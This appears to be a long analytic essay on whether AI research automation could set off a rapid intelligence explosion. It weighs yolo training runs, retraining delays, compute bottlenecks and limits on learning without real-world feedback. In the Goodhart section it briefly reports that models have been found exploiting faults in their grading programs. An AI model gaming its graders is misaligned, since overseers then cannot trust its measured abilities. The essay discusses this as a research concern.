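| One month | 8-fold | 21 months |
| Three months | 5-fold | 27 months |

With three-month rounds, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. In the nineteenth month, when the continuous version reaches infinity, the version in rounds has improved software only about 18-fold. Even this overstates the loop's speed, because it assumes each new model includes every idea found up to the day it is finished. Engineers decide most of a real run's design before it starts, so ideas found during the run would usually have to wait for the next one.

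A model with a fixed delay has a similar limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a reproduction number, R, to compare how much a small gain in capability helps later research with how much harder that research has become. If R is above 1, the effect of the gain grows with each development cycle. However much research the company does, the effect can't grow faster than R-fold per cycle (a continuous rate of ln R divided by the delay). With an R of 2 and the half-year delay that Burtsev assumes, it can at most double every six months.

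In Burtsev's fastest scenario, AI goes from broad human-level competence to superintelligence in 0.45 years, less than the half-year delay. He chose the strength of the feedback and the position of both thresholds for illustration, so the scenario isn't a forecast. But it shows why a minimum generation time doesn't guarantee that people will have several rounds in which to notice a problem, since a single round could bring an enormous gain.

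### Would retraining from scratch block an explosion?

Tom Davidson considered this objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presented as a rough research note. He concluded that retraining would slow an explosion but wouldn't prevent one.

His central guess is that software efficiency has to double five times before research runs twice as fast. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a company also has to halve the length of its training runs. It can do this with one more doubling of efficiency, by training an equally capable model with half the compute instead of a better model with the same compute. Doubling the pace therefore takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

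The delay matters more when the feedback is strong. If the pace of research would otherwise double after one software doubling, retraining raises that to two. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month case, the pace doubles after about 2.6 software doublings. By Davidson's reasoning, retraining would raise that to 3.6, an increase of nearly 40 per cent.

Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model, which gives much longer delays. It starts when AI has just taken over all AI research and software is improving about ten times as fast as today. The table shows how many months pass before the model's equations reach infinity.

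| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 100 days | First run lasts 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The two analyses reach different results because they start from different situations. The 20 per cent estimate assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up, so the runs are already short when AI takes over the research. The 100-day column assumes that research suddenly runs ten times as fast but training takes as long as it does now. Davidson concludes that an explosion that began with runs of today's length would be unlikely to finish in under ten months.

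If a single yolo run unexpectedly produced the first fully automated researcher, the company would have had no time to shorten its training runs in advance. Retraining would therefore slow the next stage more than it would after a gradual approach.

Davidson and Ord agree about more than their conclusions suggest. In his main argument, Davidson allows the length of training runs to keep halving, which satisfies Ord's condition on time. Seven halvings would shorten a 90-day run to about 17 hours and use up a 128-fold gain in efficiency. Ord would expect the halving to stop at some point, and Davidson warns that retraining could cause a much longer delay if companies can't split the work across enough chips. The spreadsheet has no separate runs, because the company continuously trains the same model with half its compute. It therefore probably understates the delay for a company that trains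 each model from scratch.

### Improving the same model again and again

A company can avoid most of this delay if it can make a large improvement without a new pretraining run. In their 2023 paper *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Pablo Villalobos and Guillem Bas reviewed tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. For each method, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark. Most methods matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

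Reasoning models have since made post-training much more important. DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented example. DeepSeek pretrained its base model, V3, in a little under two months on 2,048 chips. It then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into an experimental reasoning model, R1-Zero, in about eight days on 512 chips. This took about 4 per cent as many chip-hours as the pretraining, and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 16 per cent to over 70. A loop that needed only this kind of run could complete a round in about eight days rather than three months.

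But a training run that uses little compute isn't always short. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a much smaller model than those of the leading laboratories. Its pretraining used about 235,000 GPU-hours over about 23 days, while its post-training used only 4,000 over about 10 days. Post-training therefore used 1.7 per cent as many GPU-hours as pretraining but took more than 40 per cent as long.

Post-training has also become more expensive at the frontier. In July 2025, xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale". Companies tend to spend more on a cheap method once it gives good results, so the short rounds of early reasoning models may not last. Long tasks cause another delay, because a model has to finish an attempt before anyone can score it. If an attempt includes a two-day experiment, the score will take at least two days, even with more hardware.

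Nobody knows how many times a company can improve the same model in this way. Ord expects progress from scaffolding alone to run out quickly and notes that reinforcement learning may plateau on tasks without verifiable rewards. AI research includes many tasks that a program can score, such as making code run faster, and many that it can't, such as deciding which question is worth three months of computing. Chan and colleagues list repeated post-training as a possible way to avoid long training runs but say it is unclear how far it can go. Davidson leaves it out of his ten-month estimate but says large enough gains from it could allow a very fast takeoff.

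Repeated post-training therefore seems to be the most likely way for an explosion to move faster than the pretraining schedule allows. But it doesn't fit the idea of a single "yolo run" well, because it would consist of many short runs, and engineers could check each one before starting the next.

### Does gambling shorten the round?

A yolo run saves preparation time, but the training run takes as long as before. The following illustration shows when that helps, though all its inputs are assumptions because companies don't publish how long they prepare or how often their large runs fail. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs use only a small fraction of companies' research and development compute, but the rest is used for many kinds of work besides preparing the next large run.

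Suppose a careful company prepares for six months, trains for three, and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If a failed attempt means starting again with the same odds, the company needs an average of 1/0.9 attempts per success. At nine months per attempt, that is one successful generation every ten months. A rival that prepares for only one month and also trains for three makes an attempt every four months. If its chance of success is p, it averages 4/p months per successful generation, so it beats the careful company if p exceeds 40 per cent.

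The table applies this to the earlier odds for a yolo run with ten independent choices.

| Approach | Chance of success | Time per attempt | Average time per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full preparation | 90% | 9 months | 10 months |
| Yolo run, 90% sure of each choice | 35% | 4 months | 11.5 months |
| Yolo run, 95% sure of each choice | 60% | 4 months | 6.7 months |

Yolo runs save time only if a team gets each choice right more than about 91 per cent of the time. For a team just below that threshold, slightly better research judgement, from people or from AI, could make yolo runs the faster strategy without any change in hardware.

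The calculation assumes that engineers discover a failure only at the end of the run. If they could recognise a doomed run after one month and stop it, a failed yolo attempt would cost two months instead of four. The team with a 35 per cent chance would then average 7.7 months per success, compared with 9.8 for the careful company, and the break-even chance would fall to about 26 per cent. Good monitoring makes gambling more attractive. (Many failures would show up early, but Microsoft AI's two mixtures of training text changed places only midway through their runs.)

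I also assumed that a success is worth the same however the company achieved it, and that engineers learn nothing from a failure. Both assumptions could be wrong. In a yolo run, the team might try bolder ideas and gain more when the run works, or it might end up with a good model that nobody knows how to improve. A failed run usually gives the engineers at least some idea of what to change.

Averages also matter less in a race. Even the team with a 35 per cent chance per attempt will probably succeed within two attempts, which take eight months, while the careful company can't finish its first attempt until month nine. If three such teams gamble independently, there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one succeeds within four months. A company that cares mainly about being first might therefore gamble even when gambling is slower on average.

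Automated research could instead favour the careful company. Suppose AI made preparation ten times as fast but runs still took three months. The careful company would then need 3.6 months per attempt and average four months per success. The gambling company would need 3.1 months per attempt, so it would have to succeed more than 77 per cent of the time to do better. Skipping preparation saves little time when preparation is quick. This would change if the preparation consisted mostly of test runs that AI couldn't shorten, or if the main runs became shorter too.

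A team that never guessed wrong would still need the month of preparation and the three-month training run. With these figures, perfect judgement could cut the average round from ten months to four. Only shorter training runs or more post-training could cut it much further.

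## Could a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

Each round of the loop needs new ideas that work, and researchers usually can't tell whether an idea about training works until they have used chips to train a model with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90 per cent for experiments.

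Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments, or 50 per researcher. If it adds two million automated researchers but no hardware, about 20 researchers must share each chip, and they will think of experiments much faster than the company can run them. The automated researchers also need chips to run on. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months.

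Even Tom Davidson told Transformer that limited compute was "the strongest objection" to a software explosion. In the same article, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, said that automating research effort would be useful but would not drive enormous progress by itself.

### What a hundredfold workforce is worth

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a company minimising its costs will use about σ per cent more compute per worker. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits total output.

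The standard formula, with equal weight on each input, is:

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is compute for experiments and L is labour. Suppose all three start at 1, and automation raises L to 100 while K stays at 1. If σ is 2, the exponent inside the brackets is 0.5, so we average the square roots of 1 and 100 to get 5.5, then square that to get about 30. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so we average the reciprocals of 1 and 100 to get 0.505, then take the reciprocal of that to get about 1.98. A hundredfold increase in labour therefore multiplies research effort by about 30 when σ is 2, but by less than 2 when σ is 0.5.

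| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 0 (no replacement possible) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the growth equation for software and worked out when progress would explode on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as usual. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in the formula must exceed 1, so r would have to exceed 3 if that weight were one third. If σ is below 1, progress explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, the progress of a fixed team of people would also accelerate without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

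### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ. They collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database. Wages come from financial statements where these exist, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used chip rental rates.

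Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and research compute. In that case, σ is the slope of a line that relates compute per employee to the ratio of wages to compute prices, with both on logarithmic scales. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

In a second version, they replaced raw compute with the number of frontier-size experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. Their reasoning was that a test that was informative for GPT-2 may be far too small to be informative for GPT-4. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

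A made-up example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose a company's wages double while the price of an arithmetic operation falls tenfold, so labour becomes 20 times as expensive relative to compute. The company responds by using 2,000 times as much research compute per employee. This very strong response implies a σ of about 2.5 (ln 2,000 / ln 20).

Now suppose the company's largest training run has grown 10,000-fold over the same years. A frontier-size experiment then costs 1,000 times as much as before, so labour is 500 times cheaper relative to experiments. The company has five times as many employees but runs the same number of these experiments, so each employee has a fifth as many. A fivefold fall in experiments per employee, in response to a 500-fold change in relative price, implies a σ of only about 0.26 (ln 5 / ln 500).

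Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right, though they consider the data for the first to be better. But adding the size of training runs to the analysis lowered the estimate of σ from 2.58 to about zero, which should not have happened if raw compute were the correct measure.

Their weakest data are on research compute, because they had no yearly figures for it. A news report put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at a third of its training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. (The Epoch AI estimate for the same company and year, which may define research differently, puts experiments at nine times final training.) If the true ratio is constant, using the wrong value does no harm, because it shifts the whole line without changing its slope. If the ratio has changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second, which in effect assumes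 that the number of frontier-size experiments has never changed. The second analysis's extremely close fit to the data is little evidence that it is right, because the research figures are the training figures divided by three.

They repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Version | σ for raw compute | σ for frontier-size experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
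| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but that overstates the similarity of the first column. Its estimate of 0.89 falls on the other side of their threshold of 1, though only by about one standard error.

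With σ at 0.89 and equal weights on labour and compute, enough labour could raise research effort about 325-fold before the shortage of compute stopped any further gain. If compute had a weight of two-thirds, the limit would be about 30-fold. Either increase could compress years of progress into months before the eventual slowdown that the equation predicts. With σ near zero, there would be almost no gain.

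All of this evidence comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. Whitfill and Wu estimated how companies responded to gradual price changes, and we would have to extrapolate from that to a workforce that suddenly grows a thousandfold. Both also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

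Whether useful experiments have to get bigger as frontier models do depends partly on the kind of ideas researchers are looking for. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined where past gains came from. They started from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they retrained small models without well-known improvements, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for other improvements still left the total below a hundredfold.

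Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to a change of network design. Before the transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs, which process text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. They extrapolated this to the larger training runs of 2023 and estimated an advantage of about 350-fold for early transformers. Correcting the balance between model size and training data contributed a further 3.7-fold gain. Together, these two changes made up 88 per cent of the progress the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

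Statistical fits to past models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* had instead suggested that improvements of this kind were negligible. Gundlach and colleagues have the advantage of direct experiments, but their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the 350-fold figure is a very long extrapolation. They also did not test reinforcement learning or anything introduced after 2023.

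If they are right, the warning that larger computers have inflated the estimates of r is justified. A company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't expect the same rate of progress to continue, however many researchers it had.

Their results also give laboratories a reason to gamble other than saving time. Suppose a new design's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and it breaks even with the old design at 10¹⁹ operations. At 10¹⁸ operations, it is half as efficient as the old design, so a laboratory that tested it only at that size would reject it. At 10²⁴ operations, it would be 32 times as efficient, equal to about three years of software progress if efficiency triples each year. A yolo run could reveal that advantage.

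Tests at several sizes would probably find it too. At 10¹⁶, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations, the efficiency gain would be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and this steady doubling would give a researcher reason to test at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage with very small models. So a gain that appears only at large scale may be detectable at small scale if the trend holds.

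They also multiplied the separate gains from each improvement they had tested, including the switch from LSTMs, which predicted a total gain of 21.7-fold. When they combined the improvements, they measured 7.9-fold. A yolo run that puts ten promising ideas into one untested design will therefore probably gain less than the separate results suggest, even if every idea works.

### Smaller tests and better guesses

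The usual reply to the compute objection is that clever researchers need less compute. They could choose better experiments, learn more from small ones, or use less compute on each experiment by fixing mistakes before it starts and stopping it once the result is clear.

Whitfill and Wu allow for extrapolation from small tests in their second model. If an experiment a thousandth of the size of a frontier run reliably predicts the large result, a company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. But a constant factor doesn't change the condition for an explosion. The company starts from a better position, but extra researchers would soon run short of experiments again unless they kept getting better at extrapolating. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that more research might improve this. They also warn that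 small tests may become less informative as frontier runs grow.

Better choice of experiments links this debate to yolo runs. If one idea in 20 works, a company needs 20 tests on average for each success. If its researchers could pick ideas well enough that one in two worked, it would need only two. A yolo run takes this to the extreme by making the main training run the only test.

The saving has a limit, though. If OpenAI's researchers had needed no experiments in 2024, the company could have used the other 90 per cent of its research compute for final runs, giving them ten times as much. The company could make that gain only once, and its progress would then depend on how much compute each final run needed. Unusually good judgement in an AI system would therefore ease the hardware limit considerably but not remove it.

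### How well can models predict results?

Wen, Si and colleagues tested this kind of judgement directly in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting around a model's safety training, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and connected it to a system that searched for earlier papers. They then tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than the model's training data.

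The trained system chose the winner 77 per cent of the time. Models without the special training did no better than chance, even with the same search system. On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system got 29 right (64.4 per cent) and the majority vote of five experts got 22 right (48.9 per cent), a difference of only seven answers. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, raises the human score to 27. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, far less than a researcher would before committing a large cluster.

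Researchers rarely publish methods that failed, so ideas in published papers are an unusual sample. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas that other researchers had carried out, and it was right 63.6 per cent of the time. The system only had to predict which idea would work better, but a company deciding whether to pay for a large run also needs to know how much better.

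A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), found that specially trained small models could match or beat frontier models at such forecasts. It did not measure how much the forecasts would help someone choose which ideas to pursue.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, studied a problem closer to the one a laboratory faces. They gathered the results of 2,653 experiments, which had used about 172,000 GPU-hours, in nine research settings covering pretraining, post-training and the running of finished models. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each proposed change would help, then scored its ranking of the changes from 0 (no relation to the real order) to 1 (a perfect match). Across five settings, its average score was 0.51 when it relied on general knowledge and 0.77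 when it could read the records of earlier experiments in the same setting.

Better rankings led to better choices. When Opus 5 chose three experiments out of 16, it lost 58 per cent less gain from missing the best one if it had the records. In a longer test, the model chose 24 experiments over several rounds. Its best result was 15.8 per cent better with records from the same setting than with no records, and 11.6 per cent better with records from other settings.

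Opus 5 sometimes correctly predicted that a change that had worked elsewhere would fail. One small language model in the study already used Muon, a method for updating parameters. Results from other settings suggested that a variant of Muon would help, and a simple statistical method predicted that it would reduce the study's measure of error by 0.018. Opus 5, without any records, predicted that the variant would increase the error by 0.035, and the actual increase was 0.036.

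Access to records of past experiments mattered more than a model's raw ability. In one setting, Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models, and the weakest with the records ranked experiments slightly better than the strongest without them. Leading laboratories have far larger private records of their own experiments, including the failures, so their models may already predict results better than any published study shows.

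But these experiments were small. The pretraining models all had fewer than 200 million parameters, so the study can't show whether AI could foresee a reversal that appears only in far larger runs, like the one between Microsoft AI's two mixtures of training text. A laboratory would need to foresee such reversals to replace its most expensive tests with good guesses.

### Tasks that AI can't do, and loops that build chips

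Tasks other than experiments could also hold up automated researchers. Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the research. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly, and people had to do the rest one step at a time at their old pace, research could run at most ten times as fast. At 99 per cent, the limit would be a hundred times.

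Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit within software. Suppose a training method consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, total efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even if AI eliminates that process's compute use, total efficiency only doubles. They expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up while AI works through the parts it is good at, then stalls. An observer might reasonably mistake the start of such a spurt for an explosion.

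Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that it is implausible for the growth equation to place no limit on the workforce, because people have to divide research into separate useful tasks and then combine the results. But it still predicts that automated research will eventually produce a technological explosion.

Some research on bottlenecks counts against the sceptics. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), models several research sectors that improve one another, and also lets higher economic output pay for more research. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and 5 per cent of research automated elsewhere, growth became infinite within six years. Hard-to-automate tasks didn't prevent this if automation advanced quickly enough. In the example above,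 the human share would have to fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent and then keep falling.

The simulation is weaker evidence for a yolo-run explosion than it seems, because it allows for more and better chips. A loop that includes hardware can overcome a shortage of compute, but somebody has to design processors, build factories and connect data centres to power. Six years is also much longer than the months that people fear. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 80 per cent for chip production, 65 per cent for chip technology and 50 per cent for software, which is the only one of the three that could run entirely inside existing data centres.

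No published model seems to combine all these limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, works out when AI can replace human researchers but deliberately leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Its conditions for an explosion therefore assume that enough hardware is already available.

### Data that would settle the dispute

Laboratories could resolve much of this with figures they already have, especially on how the size of their informative experiments has changed as their largest runs have grown. If researchers still learn what they need from models of the same size as five years ago, raw compute is the better measure and labour can probably replace a lot of it. If those experiments have grown in proportion to the largest runs, the sceptics are probably right.

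Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and the compute that runs AI researchers. They found no public data on the last of these. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures to officials and independent auditors.

Better still, a laboratory could run an experiment that gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compares their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. Their cheapest proposed substitute is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

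The survey would probably not settle much, because doubling the labour makes too small a difference. In the formula with equal weights, it raises research effort by 46 per cent if σ is 2 and by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5, and few managers could estimate their team's progress precisely enough to tell these apart. Ten times the labour would multiply research effort by 4.3 if σ is 2, but by only 1.8 if σ is 0.5. A laboratory could test this now by giving some of its teams ten times as much AI labour with no extra compute for experiments.

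## Can an AI without a body become broadly superhuman inside a data centre?

Even with enough chips to keep improving itself, an AI confined to a data centre could fall short in three ways. Without a body, it might never develop real understanding. Without feedback from the outside world, it might become superb at whatever a computer can test and stay mediocre at everything else. Or it might become brilliant at everything but be unable to act on the world.

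Lacking a body and lacking feedback are separate problems, though they are easy to confuse because a body provides both feedback and a way to act. A program that manages an online shop has no body, but its daily sales figures show whether its decisions were good. Having a body also doesn't guarantee feedback about people, since a robot in an empty warehouse learns almost nothing about them.

### Does intelligence need a body?

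Supporters of embodied cognition hold that thinking develops from moving and sensing, and a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein supports them. Held and Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for daily sessions inside a striped drum. In each pair, one kitten walked around in a harness that pulled the other along in a small gondola, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to avoid an apparent drop.

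However, the passenger kittens behaved normally after two days of moving freely in a lit room. Children with muscle diseases who have never crawled or walked also generally develop normal intelligence, although they do have senses and people who respond to them. The kittens are good evidence that an animal has to move to learn to guide its movements by sight. They are much weaker evidence about learning to design training methods, because that work involves no movement.

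A related worry is that text alone can't give words any meaning. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. A 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues counts against the strongest version of this view. They trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could work out from the network's internal activity which discs lay on which squares, and when they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. So a network can learn about a thing from a record of it. But a list of moves is a complete record of an Othello game, unlike a recipe, which leaves out most of what happens in a kitchen.

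Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes a different objection. Brown University (2026) quotes him as calling the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He thinks AI needs a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions so that a system can compare them and plan. Developers would have to train it on images, video, audio and scientific data as well as text. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he told a conference that language models are useless for signals such as video and industrial sensor readings. He said this is why we still have no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere.

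LeCun often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. The 30 trillion tokens that Microsoft AI used to pretrain a large language model come to roughly the same amount. But a child who is blind from birth receives none of this visual data and still learns to talk, reason and do mathematics, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of what a mind needs.

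LeCun also has a stake in the argument, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build the alternative, though the companies he criticises have invested far more money in the opposite view. His evidence is strong for robots and cars, but weaker for mathematics and programming, where language models have improved quickly.

Even if LeCun is right, AI may not need a body. A company can train a world model in a data centre on stored video and sensor recordings. LeCun's objection is mainly about which kind of model will succeed, and a yolo run could also try the kind he favours.

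### The Goodhart Singularity

Lack of feedback is a more serious problem for the data-centre scenario. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce superhuman ability in most other fields. He takes his title from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. His argument runs:

1. A system gets good at most tasks only by practising them.
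2. For most tasks, AI companies have plenty of writing about the work but no record of anyone doing it.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help where there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap. Automated researchers can't check a simulation of work they don't yet understand, and some of the information, such as what customers will choose, doesn't exist until they choose it.
5. So superhuman ability in most fields other than coding will have to wait until companies use AI throughout the economy, or until AI companies rebuild parts of the economy themselves.

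Reed's evidence for the first step is how developers improve models today. Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for reinforcement learning, describes an engineer spending a week on one environment to fix one observed failure. He thinks companies would not need so many separate environments if practice in one area improved ability everywhere.

Reed illustrates the second step with the card game Dominion. Anthropic's Claude writes persuasively about Dominion strategy but isn't very good at playing it, because it learned from people's advice rather than from playing. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary. Code is the main exception, because published code is the work itself rather than advice about how to do it.

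On simulations, he reports that human software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. If graders misjudge code that often, an automated researcher is unlikely to have a reliable test of whether a new model could win an election.

A flawed test could greatly exaggerate progress. Suppose automated researchers make 1,000 variants of a model and keep the one with the best score. Each score is the variant's true ability plus an error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the winner scores about 4.6 points above the mean, but its true ability is only 2.3 points above the mean. If the errors have a standard deviation of three points instead, the winner scores about 10 points above the mean, but its true ability is only about 1 point above it.

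In this example, the real gain shrinks but never vanishes. Reed's conclusion holds only if there is a worse kind of error, in which a variant can get an enormous score without being any better, for instance by exploiting a fault in the grading program. Choosing the highest score would then mostly select such variants. Developers have found models that exploit their graders, so the worry is reasonable, but they can fix the graders when they notice.

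Reed's argument is weakest in its claim about practice. People also practise, but a good engineer who moves into a new industry doesn't start from nothing. An AI might leave the data centre with little knowledge of business and then learn the job very quickly. Reed replies that nobody could develop such a learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But researchers can measure how quickly a system learns something new by keeping some tasks hidden until the test, which is roughly what ARC-AGI-3 does with its unfamiliar games. Nobody knows whether a system that learns new games quickly would also learn to run a company quickly.

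Ord's doubts about reinforcement learning without verifiable rewards support the same conclusion. He argues that even with unlimited computing power, current reinforcement learning methods might not succeed in fields where no algorithm can cleanly rate the quality of an answer. He also notes that training data leave out a lot, especially knowledge that people can't put into words or that depends on context. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn some things.

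Suppose a company wants a model that gives better advice on a merger. With a thousand times the compute, the model could generate a thousand times as many plans, but it would still have to choose one. A program can't score the plans, expert judges may disagree, and the merger will take years to succeed or fail. More compute would help the model anticipate objections and correct its arithmetic, but it wouldn't show whether the two companies' staff will get along.

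### An explosion through deployment

If an AI needs experience of the world, a company could provide that experience by putting many copies of the AI to work. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, described this in 2025 as a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". This depends on continual learning, which is the ability to keep learning while working.

Today's language models mostly can't learn from experience after training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the human brain stores new memories quickly in the hippocampus and gradually updates the neocortex. A language model's parameters change during training, but not when a user tells it in a chat that it did a good job. It can write notes for its next session, but Dwarkesh Patel considers this a poor substitute. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*,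 he imagines a student who tries the saxophone once and writes down what she learned for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. He doubts that any student would learn to play well this way, however many took a turn.

With continual learning, copies of one model could do thousands of different jobs and pool what they learned. A problem that comes up once in 10,000 working days might appear once in a person's forty-year career, but 10,000 copies would between them meet it about once a day. Patel thinks this pooling could cause an intelligence explosion even if researchers found no better algorithms.

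More copies can't speed up every kind of learning, though. If it takes two years to find out whether a product will keep selling, a million copies will still need two years. Patel also expects diminishing returns. In a passage that a reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast site quotes, he says the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work, but the next thousand would learn less.

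Patel's doubts about progress without continual learning are more open to question. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that companies have no reason to train models to use a web browser or Excel if those models will soon learn on the job. But a company might do this simply because customers will pay for the skill this year. thezvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* also rejects Patel's view that models without continual learning would not transform the economy, arguing that people would find ways to build around what the models can already do.

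An explosion through deployment would look very different from the feared yolo run. Customers would see the AI improving at their workplaces, competitors could study it, and the company would depend on its customers to share data. This kind of explosion would probably be slower than a software explosion and much harder to hide, although the lessons from all the deployed copies might give one company an enormous lead.

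A laboratory is never completely sealed off, either. AI companies already have many customers, and their own engineers use their models every day. Automated researchers could therefore start with a large stock of real problems, especially in programming. But these problems would go out of date if research sped up tenfold while customers kept working at their usual pace.

### Mathematics, code and the laboratory

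Reed's argument is least convincing for AI research itself. Automated researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's loss on unseen text, or whether new code runs faster. The models they study are already in the data centre, so they can practise on them directly. Even the choice of research questions, which no program can score, is partly tested when researchers build the next model. Reed accepts that coding is an exception and that AI companies benefit from being their own customers. So he gives a good reason to doubt that an explosion would quickly become broad, but little reason to doubt that one could happen in AI research.

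Mathematics is even easier to check. A program can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. This check doesn't establish whether the theorem was worth proving, but it can reliably reward millions of attempts without a laboratory or customers.

In 2026, AI seemed to exceed one forecaster's expectations in two fields where a computer can check much of the work. The evidence is only one person's review of their January predictions, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). By early March, the forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete already seemed too cautious. The forecaster had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, that prediction seemed to have failed too, although on a closer look the result was more ambiguous.

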